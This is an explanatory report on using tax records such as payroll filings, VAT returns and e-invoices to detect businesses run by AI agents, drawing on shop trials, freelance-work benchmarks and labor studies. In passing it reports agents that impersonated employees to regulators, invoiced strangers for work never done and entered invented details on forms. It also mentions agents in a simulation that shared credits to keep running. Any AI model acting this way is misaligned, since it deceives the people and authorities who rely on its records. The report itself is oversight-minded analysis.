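# Using Tax Records to Detect Business Run by AI Agents

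## What tax authorities can see, and why look there for AI-run business

Tax authorities are the government bodies that assess and collect taxes, such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States or HM Revenue and Customs in Britain. They gather regular reports on what firms sell, what they buy, whom they employ and how much profit they make. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as buying, selling or writing code, with little human direction. An AI-run business is one in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. If such businesses became common, the change should leave some trace in tax reports, perhaps as lower wages for the same sales or larger payments to AI suppliers. It is less certain that an analyst could interpret that trace correctly, and early enough for a government to respond.

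Tax records are a useful place to look because the law requires firms to file them, whereas a survey about AI use depends on firms choosing to answer and understanding the question. The records also cover most of the formal economy, and nearly all of them are now filed digitally. *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), a survey of 58 jurisdictions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that in 2023 taxpayers electronically filed 99% of value added tax returns, 96% of company tax returns and close to 90% of personal income tax returns.

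### The records

Names and deadlines differ between countries, but most of what a tax authority knows about a business comes from the following records.

| Record | Who files it | What it contains | When it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll filing | The employer | Each employee's name, pay and the tax taken from that pay | Every payday, month or quarter |
| VAT return | A business registered for VAT | Total sales and purchases for the period, and the VAT on each | Monthly or quarterly |
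| Electronic invoice | Usually the seller | The seller, buyer, price and VAT of a single sale | At or near the time of sale |
| Company tax return | The company | A year's revenue, costs and profit, often with the accounts attached | Once a year, often many months after the year ends |
| Platform report | An online marketplace or app | The identity and earnings of each seller who uses it | Once a year |
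| Transfer-pricing file | A multinational group | What each company in the group does, and what the companies charge one another | Once a year, or only when the authority asks |

Value added tax (VAT) is a tax on sales. Each firm charges it to customers, then deducts the VAT it has paid its own suppliers. Most countries have a VAT, though the United States does not. A VAT return gives only totals, so it might show that a design studio spent 40,000 on supplies in a quarter without showing who the suppliers were. Many countries also require firms to send the tax authority electronic invoices in a fixed digital format, which show each sale and its supplier. Some authorities already use these invoices to fill in taxpayers' VAT returns in advance. OECD's *Welcome to the tech enabled tax administration of the future* (2025) reports that close to 40% of authorities can fill in returns this way.

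Platform reports cover people and firms that sell through an intermediary, such as drivers on a ride-hailing app or illustrators on a freelance marketplace. Transfer pricing is how companies in the same group set the prices they charge each other. If a German company pays its Irish sister company for software, the price moves profit from one country to the other, and the companies have to justify that price in their transfer pricing file.

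Employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority in payroll filings. Tax officials call this third-party reporting because the report comes from someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer, bank or platform. It is harder to evade than a taxpayer's own declaration, since a false figure usually needs a second party's help. Employers also withhold tax, deducting it before they pay the worker. An employer who owes someone 3,000 for the month might send 600 to the tax authority and pay the worker 2,400. The state then has both the tax and a record of who earned the income.

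None of these records normally has a line for work done by AI agents. An agent draws no wage, so no employer withholds tax on its work or names it in a payroll filing. The firm records the agent's cost as a purchase from an AI company, and any savings end up in higher profit or lower prices. An analyst has to infer the agent's presence from these figures, which could change in much the same way if the firm replaced employees with outside contractors.

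Comparing records helps with this kind of inference, and tax officials already do it for other purposes. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, an International Growth Centre guide by Mittra, Siwale and colleagues (2026), describes a screen on which an auditor can compare a firm's company tax with the salaries it pays and the VAT on its invoices. Tanzania has joined data from electronic sales registers to taxpayer files to flag VAT discrepancies. But the guide also reports that in Uganda's VAT data, sellers and buyers gave different values for their trade in 79% of the monthly observations on pairs of firms, and the tax authority had not noticed. A system that looked for small shifts between wages and purchases would have trouble telling them from such errors. Developing countries also often keep tax, customs and social security records in separate systems with no common identifier,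 so nobody can match one firm's entries across them.

### Why anyone wants the measurement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for measuring AI's place in the economy. The paper is about how people might lose influence over their societies without any sudden seizure of power by AI. It proposes measuring AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP) "as a distinct category from either labor or capital", the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without a person checking.

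They want separate measures because the usual ones could still look healthy. In one of their scenarios, output grows quickly and people remain well off, while AI systems control more of the resources and make more of the decisions. GDP would rise. Labor's share of GDP, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, would eventually fall, but that alone would not show that AI was the cause.

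Tax records are more useful for some of these measures than for others. GDP is roughly the sum of the value each firm adds, and in the simple case a firm's value added equals its wages plus its profit. Both appear in tax records, so an authority could at least see wages becoming a smaller share of value added. But the records lack the information needed to split the rest between AI and ordinary capital. Unsupervised spending is harder to measure, because an invoice shows that a firm paid for something but not whether a person approved the payment. The records contain almost nothing about corporate decisions.

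Kulveit and colleagues also raise a concern about taxation itself. Most governments are funded by taxes on their citizens' work and spending. Such a government needs people to be productive and reasonably cooperative, which gives it a motive, quite apart from elections, to educate them, keep the law predictable and listen to them. If AI systems came to do a large part of the work, a large part of the revenue would come from the profits of AI, and the government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent the rentier state, which is funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue. There, they write, the absence of taxation reduces people's engagement in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the groups it needs.

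The state could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds. The paper argues that this would protect people's incomes but worsen their political position, because citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for their living, giving it economic leverage over them.

The strength of this argument depends on the comparison with oil, which is loose. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for decades and remains a democracy, so outside income does not determine the outcome where strong institutions came first. The paper does not estimate how far the tax base would have to shift before governments behaved differently. Still, a finance ministry can check the first step of the argument against its own accounts, and that step matters to the ministry whether or not the rest holds. Tax administrations collect on average 63% of government revenue, according to OECD figures,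 and a government that relies heavily on taxing wages would want to know if something else were replacing them.

### What agents can now do for pay

All this would be premature if agents could not do paid work, and until recently they mostly could not. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, most of them obtained from professionals on Upwork, including architectural plans, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and about $633. Agents received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

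Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best rate on the index had reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a rise from one project in forty to about two in five in thirteen months.

At this pace, tax returns can be out of date by the time they arrive. A British company whose financial year matches the calendar year has until the end of December 2026 to file its return for 2025. For most or all of 2025, the best agent failed 97.5% of these projects. Payroll filings and electronic invoices are far more current, which is a strong argument for building any warning on them first.

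In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on jobs that had taken people longer, so there is little reason to expect AI work to appear first in small sales. The Center capped spending on the most expensive model it tested at $150 per project, well below the average price of the human work but not far below the median. When the agent succeeds, the saving can be large enough to tempt a firm.

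Running a business takes more than completing commissions, however. The index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, and its agents never have to find a client or chase a payment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This is compatible with the index's results, because a firm can make money from a worker who succeeds two times in five if checking the work is cheap. For now, that suggests businesses in which agents do much of the production and people still inspect the results. The two tests establish that firms could hand a good deal of paid work to agents, but they don't measure how many firms have done so.

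### What tax authorities use AI for today

Tax authorities have themselves adopted AI quickly. In 2016, 9% of the administrations in the OECD survey used it; by 2023, 69% did, and another 24% were putting it in place. Mittra and colleagues cite a lower figure from a different OECD inventory, in which 48.5% of administrations actively use AI.

OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) finds that tax authorities use AI most to detect fraud and evasion, and that another large use is risk assessment, which means scoring taxpayers to decide whom to examine. Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that 79% of the OECD members that use AI in tax administration apply it to enforcement and compliance. OECD's *Tax administration* gives several examples: Greek officials search satellite images for undeclared swimming pools, the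 French authority compares aerial photographs with property declarations, and an Austrian team runs models over millions of tax cases to flag errors and non-compliance. Other authorities use AI to answer taxpayers' questions, and Brazil uses it to group similar appeals.

These systems can be fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026) reports that, according to an OECD official speaking in June 2026, some authorities had cut the time they spend tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three. But the systems look for a mismatch between what a taxpayer declared and what is true. An AI-run business may declare everything correctly and pay on time. It would then have to stand out by the proportions of its accounts or by how they change.

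Trend analysis is closer to what detecting AI-run business would require. According to the OECD, 79% of tax administrations that analyze large data sets use them to identify trends, and 64% use them to forecast revenue. An authority that already forecasts wage tax by industry has most of the data it would need to investigate why wage tax in one industry was falling while sales held up. It may also have the staff, since around 85% of administrations reported having the skills and infrastructure for such analysis.

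As of December 2026, no tax authority is known to use its records to detect AI-run business, and no published proposal to do so has been found. An authority could be doing it quietly, since few of them publish how they select cases. In a related idea, reported in Thomson Reuters' *Firms need to keep pace with govt AI adoption, tax pro says*, a tax adviser named Peterson imagines the IRS receiving withholding and other income data every week or two instead of once a year. Data would then arrive fast enough for a warning system, though Peterson's aim is better enforcement of existing tax law.

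The other related debate, over whether to tax AI at all, faces the same problem of definition as detection does. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the economist Spencer Bastani points out that it is hard to define whether a "robot" replaces workers or merely makes capital more productive. The accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider thinks definition could become easier with autonomous agents, because their programmers do not entirely control them. That may be true for a lawyer drafting a statute, who can ask how the software works. But a tax analyst starts from a firm's sales, purchases and payroll, which do not show whether software acts autonomously, and so needs a definition that can be at least partly tested against those figures.

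## Deciding what counts as an AI-run business

A firm can hand its work to AI agents gradually, so it may not become AI-run on any single day. For example, a translation agency might start with ten translators who use AI for first drafts. A year later, agents might take the orders, translate, set the prices and send the bills, while the owner reads samples and steps in when something looks wrong. Later, the owner might stop reading the samples. An agent that sells translations and spends the proceeds with no identifiable person behind it would be a further step.

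These stages can serve as four grades.

| Grade | Who makes the daily decisions | What would move it to the next grade | Do tax forms ask about that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted firm | Staff, with AI tools | Agents take over routine decisions about orders, prices and purchases | Not usually |
| 2. Supervised AI-run business | Agents, under an owner or manager who checks and overrules them | The owner or manager stops checking | Rarely, and only indirectly |
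| 3. Unsupervised AI-run business | Agents, while a nominal owner holds the title and collects the profit | No known person owns the business | Registration forms ask for a name |
| 4. Ownerless agent | The agent alone | None | It may file nothing |

An AI-assisted firm becomes AI-run when agents make the routine decisions that staff used to make. A manager who looks at a suggested price each morning and accepts it is still making the decision, even with little thought. If the agent changes prices overnight and the manager learns of it from a weekly summary, the agent is making the decision. The usual tax returns have no question about who makes these decisions, and a large AI bill doesn't prove that a firm is AI-run, since a fully staffed firm can have one too.

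Tax forms contain little other information about whether an owner supervises the business. A partial exception is Schedule C, the form on which sole proprietors in the United States report business income. It includes a question about whether the owner materially participated in running the business, because the law limits the losses an absent owner can deduct. But an owner who answers no may have hired a human manager, and corporations file different forms.

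Registration forms are better at establishing that somebody owns the business. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identification, which means tying each action of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Even an unsupervised business has such a person, who may do nothing except collect the profit, so a name on a form doesn't show whether that person does any work. In Sweden, a foreign company that opens a branch must appoint a managing director, who registers it, according to verksamt.se's *Frequently asked questions*. Delaware requires company directors to be human, according to Arbel and colleagues, but *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the state is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies.

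### What happened when agents ran shops

The best-documented trials come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run. In the first half of 2025, the two companies put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

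Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better research tools and shops in three cities. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase, and people also had to rescue it from bad deals. It was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

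Claudius's shop was a supervised AI-run business, and a tax authority would have had almost no chance of detecting it. Claudius is not a legal person, so its sales would belong to Anthropic or Andon Labs, and the revenue from a few fridges would be too small to notice in either company's total.

Andon Labs then opened a shop called Andon Market. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects press reports on it. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave a corporate credit card and $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. About five months later, $60,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

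Accounts of who was in charge at Andon Market conflict. *On Running a Real Business*, a post the shop published in the name of its AI agent, Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and staff schedules, most without human input. It says Luna consults "the Board" when its tools fail or it is unsure about strategy. An SFGate reporter who visited the shop wrote that people had to rubber-stamp every decision, and a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist.

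The best-recorded decision supports a middle view and fits the supervised grade. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Establishing this took press interviews and conversation logs, which a tax analyst normally doesn't have.

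Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them. In the payroll filing, the tax authority would see a technology company with two more employees. An analyst who searched only for firms without employees would miss the shop.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Associated Press (2026) reports that baristas make the coffee while Mona oversees almost everything else, including hiring and stock, and that sales in the first weeks were more than $5,700. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a starting stake of 300,000 kronor fell to 18,486 in under three months. Some of that money was probably spent on setting up, since the period began a month before the café opened.

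Business Today (2026) reports that Mona also filed the café's tax-registration paperwork, though the same article repeats a claim that the café was profitable, so it is not the most reliable source. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Andon Labs signed the lease, and the tax file would presumably carry its name or that of a Swedish company or branch it had set up. According to verksamt.se, a new Swedish company has to apply for VAT and employer registration. Neither registration would show the tax agency that Mona was the manager.

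A test at the end of November 2026 came closer to an unsupervised business. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each thought up and launched five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, 77 hours to trade and no human help. All fifteen lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, excluding computing costs. One, Translated by Tomorrow, made a single sale and lost $104. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, because it spent little on advertising. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, so the details agents give when registering a business may be unreliable.

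Agents can also corrupt sales records. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, but one had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. If they had gone through a national electronic invoicing system, the tax authority could have recorded the agent as a busy new firm.

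Models do much better in simulation, evidently because real customers and suppliers are harder to deal with. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has them run an imaginary vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500.

Some AI-run businesses may make money despite the losses in these trials. The trials come from companies that publish their experiments, while someone whose agents earn a steady profit has little reason to advertise it. Most of the trials also started without customers. An established translation agency already has customers and could have agents take over production. The Remote Labor Index shows agents improving fast at this kind of work. More firms may soon try, since Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening Pion, the platform it runs its businesses on, to outside users through a waiting list.

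None of these trials reached the ownerless grade, because a company set up each one and paid the bills. Anthropic suggests that more capable AIs may in time have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. The nearest laboratory evidence comes from *AI Agent Economics*, in which Zhang and Shang (2026) placed groups of six agents in simulated worlds where each agent needed credits to keep running. When tasks that earned credits were scarce, agents gave and lent one another credits, although nobody had told them to. They made no transfers in a world without tasks. The credits were not money, so this is weak evidence about what an agent with a bank account would do.

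### The translation agency example

To see what the records would contain, suppose the translation agency sells 1,000,000 euros of translations a year, first with ten employees and later with none. All figures exclude VAT, and wages include everything the firm pays to employ its staff.

| Euros a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Employees | 10 | 0 |
| Wages | 600,000 | 0 |
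| AI services | 0 | 200,000 |
| Other purchases | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Profit | 250,000 | 700,000 |
| Value added (wages plus profit) | 850,000 | 700,000 |
| Wages as a share of value added | 71% | 0% |

Of the 600,000 euros that went to employees, 150,000 now goes to purchases, which rise from 150,000 to 300,000, and 450,000 goes to profit. The firm's value added falls by 150,000 because it buys more of the work from outside, although its customers receive the same translations at the same price.

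A real case would be less tidy than this example. An agency would probably let its translators go over several years, and it would already have been paying for some AI tools. The 700,000 profit might not last either, because if rival agencies made the same change, they would compete on price and the saving would pass to customers. An analyst would then see sales and wages falling together, much as they would in an ordinary slump in demand for translation.

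### Different deciders can leave the same records

More than one kind of business could have the sales, wages, purchases and profit in the "after" column. The owner might spend all day correcting the AI's drafts and take the profit instead of a salary, which would make this a one-person, AI-assisted firm. She might leave the work to agents and review their decisions every evening. Or she might live abroad and check the bank balance twice a year.

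Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, prove a related result about income tax. The standard theory assumes that a government can see what a worker earns but not how productive she is or how hard she works, and that she chooses her own hours well. Zhang and colleagues consider a worker whose hours depend on an AI agent, such as a driver whose app decides which shifts to offer. The agent may get her preferences wrong, or may also serve the platform's interests. The government then also cannot see the rule by which the agent turns her preferences into decisions.

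This matters because of a standard piece of reasoning about small changes. Someone who has chosen her hours well is at the point where the last hour's pay, after tax, is just worth the effort. If a tax rise leads her to work slightly less, she loses the pay and saves the effort, and the two roughly cancel. The government then only has to count the extra tax she pays on the rest of her income. An agent may have stopped at a different point. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting gap the execution wedge and write it as

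U_c(1 − T′) + U_ℓ/θ

Here T′ is the tax rate on the next euro, θ is what she earns per hour, U_c is the value to her of another euro to spend, and U_ℓ is the value to her of another hour of work, which is negative because work is tiring. The sum is zero if she chose well, negative if she is working too much, and positive if she is working too little.

Suppose two drivers each earn 30,000 euros and keep 70 cents of each extra euro. The first chose her own hours, so the effort of earning her last euro is as bad for her as losing 70 cents. The second has an agent that favors the platform and has filled her week, and for her that effort is as bad as losing 90 cents. A small tax rise then leads each of them to earn 100 euros less. For the first driver, the lost pay and the saved effort cancel out. The second loses 70 euros of take-home pay but avoids effort she would give 90 euros to avoid, so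 working less leaves her about 20 euros better off. The tax authority sees the same income and the same response from both drivers, so it cannot tell from these that the tax rise helped the second driver more.

The paper proves that whole economies can have the same distribution of income and the same responses to tax, yet a reform can affect people's welfare differently in each. In an experiment of 4,500 runs, five AI models chose working hours from a menu. When instructed only to serve the worker, they picked the best-scoring option in essentially every run. When given conflicting objectives, one model still mostly did so, while others moved the hours up, down or in both directions. Hidden rules of this kind could therefore differ between AI models.

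Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers the welfare effects of taxing people's income, not company accounts or AI detection. It does suggest that a perfect record of an outcome can fail to reveal who chose it, as with the three versions of the translation agency. But the fact that differently run firms can have matching records does not mean that many do. A tax authority also has far more data on each firm than one income figure, including its suppliers, payroll dates and invoice timing. AI-run firms may differ from others in some of these, but this needs to be tested on real firms.

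### What a warning system should look for

AI-assisted firms are a poor target because they are already common and people still make the decisions. AI agents with no owner would be the most alarming find, but there is no documented case of one running a business, and such an agent might never register for tax.

That leaves supervised and unsupervised AI-run businesses, and a warning system should count the two together. The unsupervised ones matter more for the worry that people will lose influence over the economy, but the system could not pick them out from the accounts, because an owner can stop supervising without changing any figure in them. Counting both also gives earlier notice, because many unsupervised businesses will probably have been supervised first. An authority that wants to know which kind it has found will have to ask the owner.

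AI-run firms' share of an industry is better measured by sales, which VAT returns report, than by number of firms. A count of firms would mislead because agents can start businesses cheaply. Andon Labs' fifteen businesses, for example, would add fifteen firms to the count but only $826 in combined sales. Share of sales will understate how much of the industry's work AI-run firms do if they charge less than their rivals, since an agency that halved its prices would show half the sales for the same work.

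There is no official threshold for a meaningful share, but ten percent of an industry's sales is a reasonable starting point, as the translation agency example illustrates. In an industry of 100 such agencies, if one replaced all its staff with AI agents, wages across the industry would fall from 70.6% of value added to 70.0%. A slightly better year for profits could cause the same change. If ten agencies replaced their staff, the figure would fall to 64.7%, which would be hard to overlook in an industry whose wage share is normally steady.

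A 10% threshold would also leave some time to respond. If the share doubled every year, it would reach 80% three years after an alert at 10%, but only one year after an alert at 40%. An industry whose wage share already swings by five or six points from year to year would need a higher threshold, or several quarters of movement in the same direction before an alert.

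## Reading payroll filings

The wages in that calculation come from payroll filings, which also include details about each worker. Employers report each worker's name, pay and tax, and normally a tax or social security number. Other details and filing schedules vary by country. British employers file on or before each payday and include dates of birth and a rough band of weekly hours. American employers send the IRS totals every quarter and a form for each worker once a year, while the states collect each worker's wages quarterly for unemployment insurance. In Denmark, the tax authorities compile a monthly register of every job's earnings, hours, occupation and industry. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses this register to study AI at work.

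Occupation is the most valuable of these details, because AI can do much more of a translator's job than a roofer's. British and US federal payroll filings don't include every worker's occupation, so analysts who use them have to rely on the employer's industry instead.

Analysts can add up payroll filings across employers to see whether hiring is falling in the jobs AI does best, or they can compare one firm's payroll with its sales.

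### Hiring across the economy

Hiring usually changes before total employment does. Suppose that in the industry of 100 translation agencies with ten employees each, 150 of the 1,000 employees leave every year and the agencies normally replace them all. If the agencies start replacing only half, hires fall by 50% in the first year and employment falls by 7.5%, without any dismissals. To avoid counting seasonal staff who return, an analyst can count a hire only when a worker's number appears on an employer's filing after being absent from that employer's filings for, say, a year.

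The most detailed evidence of such a fall comes from the records of ADP, a private company that runs payroll for American firms with over 26 million employees in total. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to examine employment since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and their revised version (2026) extends the data to June 2026. They follow a fixed set of firms month by month, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They match job titles to occupations and sort the occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings made with the AI model GPT-4 of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

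Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

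Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before in both the most and the least exposed occupations. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. That distinction matters here because firms that use agents hand over whole tasks to them.

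Earlier versions of the paper gave a gap of 13%, then 16%. Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for shocks to each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19%. By the simpler measure used for the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, eleven months earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the ADP results every month. In an ADP Research post also titled *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reports that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. Across all ages, employment in highly exposed jobs still grew by 0.1%, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed jobs.

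Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Their estimate hardly changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but controlling for its share of college graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. It is unclear how to interpret this, because the pandemic may have left young graduates less prepared, which would be a separate cause, or AI may be best at what colleges teach. Exposed jobs had also boomed in 2020 and were falling back before ChatGPT existed, although by November 2022 they had returned to their earlier position and then kept falling. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls, so the earlier falls probably had other causes.

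The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. But the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Those are industries where one would expect AI-run businesses to appear early.

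### Why other studies find little

Denmark's tax records seem at first to contradict this. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to the monthly register. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not, before and after November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

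Young people's employment had fallen in several exposed Danish occupations too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate from the margin of error that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

The two studies reach different results largely because they make different comparisons. The ADP study compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, regardless of employer. The Danish study looks only at exposed jobs and compares employers that adopted AI with those that didn't. If every translation agency stopped hiring because it expected AI to take over the work, the ADP study would detect the drop in hiring, but the Danish study would largely miss it. If demand for translation fell for a reason unrelated to AI, the ADP study would show a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, while the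 Danish study would correctly find no effect of adoption.

The Danish records also end in December 2024, when agents still failed at nearly all paid freelance work. The study counted employers as adopters if they encouraged staff to use chatbots, which is a much smaller change than letting agents take customers' orders. The result is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on Danish pay by 2024, but weak evidence about agents in 2026.

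Later French findings resemble the Danish ones. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment has changed no differently at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms. But an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, summarized in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), finds that junior jobs have shrunk relative to senior ones at firms that adopt AI. It infers adoption from job advertisements that mention AI skills, whereas the Danish researchers asked workers. A firm that advertises for such skills may be making deeper changes than one that only lets its workers use a chatbot.

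Unemployment surveys don't show when graduates take worse jobs, because those graduates are still employed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. But the Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among graduates from the most exposed college majors, initial employment fell by 5 points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Payroll filings would show that move.

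Tax authorities without data on workers' occupations can still do a version of this analysis. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, uses government records that match workers to employers, and measures exposure by industry and state. After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. The paper attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to changes in monetary policy. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because the number of employees, its denominator, had fallen. Analysts should therefore track the number of hires as well as the rate.

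A fall in junior hiring does not show that AI runs a business, because most of the firms behind these figures are probably AI-assisted ones that have stopped recruiting beginners. The ADP sample follows only firms that stay in business and includes few with under ten employees, so it would miss most new AI-run firms. A tax authority could avoid that gap because it has the filings of every registered employer. For a warning system, the hiring figures are most useful for choosing which industries to examine firm by firm.

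### Sales and payroll within a firm

Within a firm, the pattern to look for is sales that stay steady or grow while payroll shrinks. Sales per employee and value added per employee both measure this. The table shows the two ratios for the translation agency as it lets its ten employees go, assuming that costs change evenly along the way.

| Euros a year | 10 employees | 5 employees | 2 employees | No employees |
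|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wages | 600,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| AI services and other purchases | 150,000 | 225,000 | 270,000 | 300,000 |
| Profit | 250,000 | 475,000 | 610,000 | 700,000 |
| Value added | 850,000 | 775,000 | 730,000 | 700,000 |
| Sales per employee | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | Undefined |
| Value added per employee | 85,000 | 155,000 | 365,000 | Undefined |
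| Wages per 100 euros of sales | 60 | 30 | 12 | 0 |

Both ratios climb steeply until the last column, where they are undefined because the divisor is zero. A database might then drop the agency or record an error, even though this is when the agency is of most interest. Wages per 100 euros of sales avoids the problem, since it falls smoothly from 60 to zero.

Value added per employee requires more data than sales per employee but is less likely to be misleading. Suppose the agency had kept two employees and given the other eight people's work to freelancers for 400,000 euros, with its remaining purchases still at 150,000. Sales per employee would be 500,000, the same as with AI. Value added would be 450,000, or 225,000 per employee, compared with 365,000 with AI, because the freelancers cost more than the AI. This difference would narrow and could disappear if AI suppliers raised their prices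 or competition forced the agency to cut its prices.

An analyst could begin by flagging firms whose sales held steady or rose over four quarters while their headcount fell by at least a third. These figures are illustrative, and the right ones would depend on the industry. The analyst would need to exclude very small firms, perhaps those that started with fewer than five employees, because a firm of three loses a third of its staff when one person resigns. The analyst would also need to treat companies in the same group as one firm, because one company may employ the staff who produce another's sales.

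The sales figure has to come from another record, usually the VAT return, and it has to be recent. Humlum and Vestergaard had monthly payroll data to the end of 2024 but firms' financial data only to 2022, so they could not have calculated either ratio for the period they were studying.

### Businesses with no employees

Having no employees is normal for a business, which limits the usefulness of simply searching for businesses that sell a lot and employ nobody. Using tax records, the US Census Bureau counted nearly 30 million businesses without paid employees in 2022, with combined receipts of more than $1.5 trillion. In Britain, about 4.1 million private businesses, roughly 74% of the total, had no employees at the start of 2024. The British figure includes companies whose only employee is a director, so a one-person company may file payroll and still be counted as having no employees.

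These figures are from before agents could do much paid work, so they are a reasonable baseline. A sudden rise in the number of such businesses would be weak evidence by itself, since people also start them when they lose a job or want a second income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that US business applications are well above their pre-pandemic level, and cite early evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams.

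Receipts are more informative than the number of businesses. The American businesses averaged somewhat over $50,000 each, about what one person might earn from part-time or modestly paid work. The translation agency, with a million euros in sales and no staff, would be far above that. So would a trader who buys machinery for 900,000 euros and resells it for a million, or a company that collects rent on an office block. Filtering by value added removes the trader, whose margin is only 100,000 euros, and filtering by industry code should remove the landlord. That leaves a much shorter list of businesses that sell services, add a lot of value and pay no wages. Their declared figures deserve extra caution, because they have no employees who could contradict the owner.

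### Other reasons for a shrinking payroll

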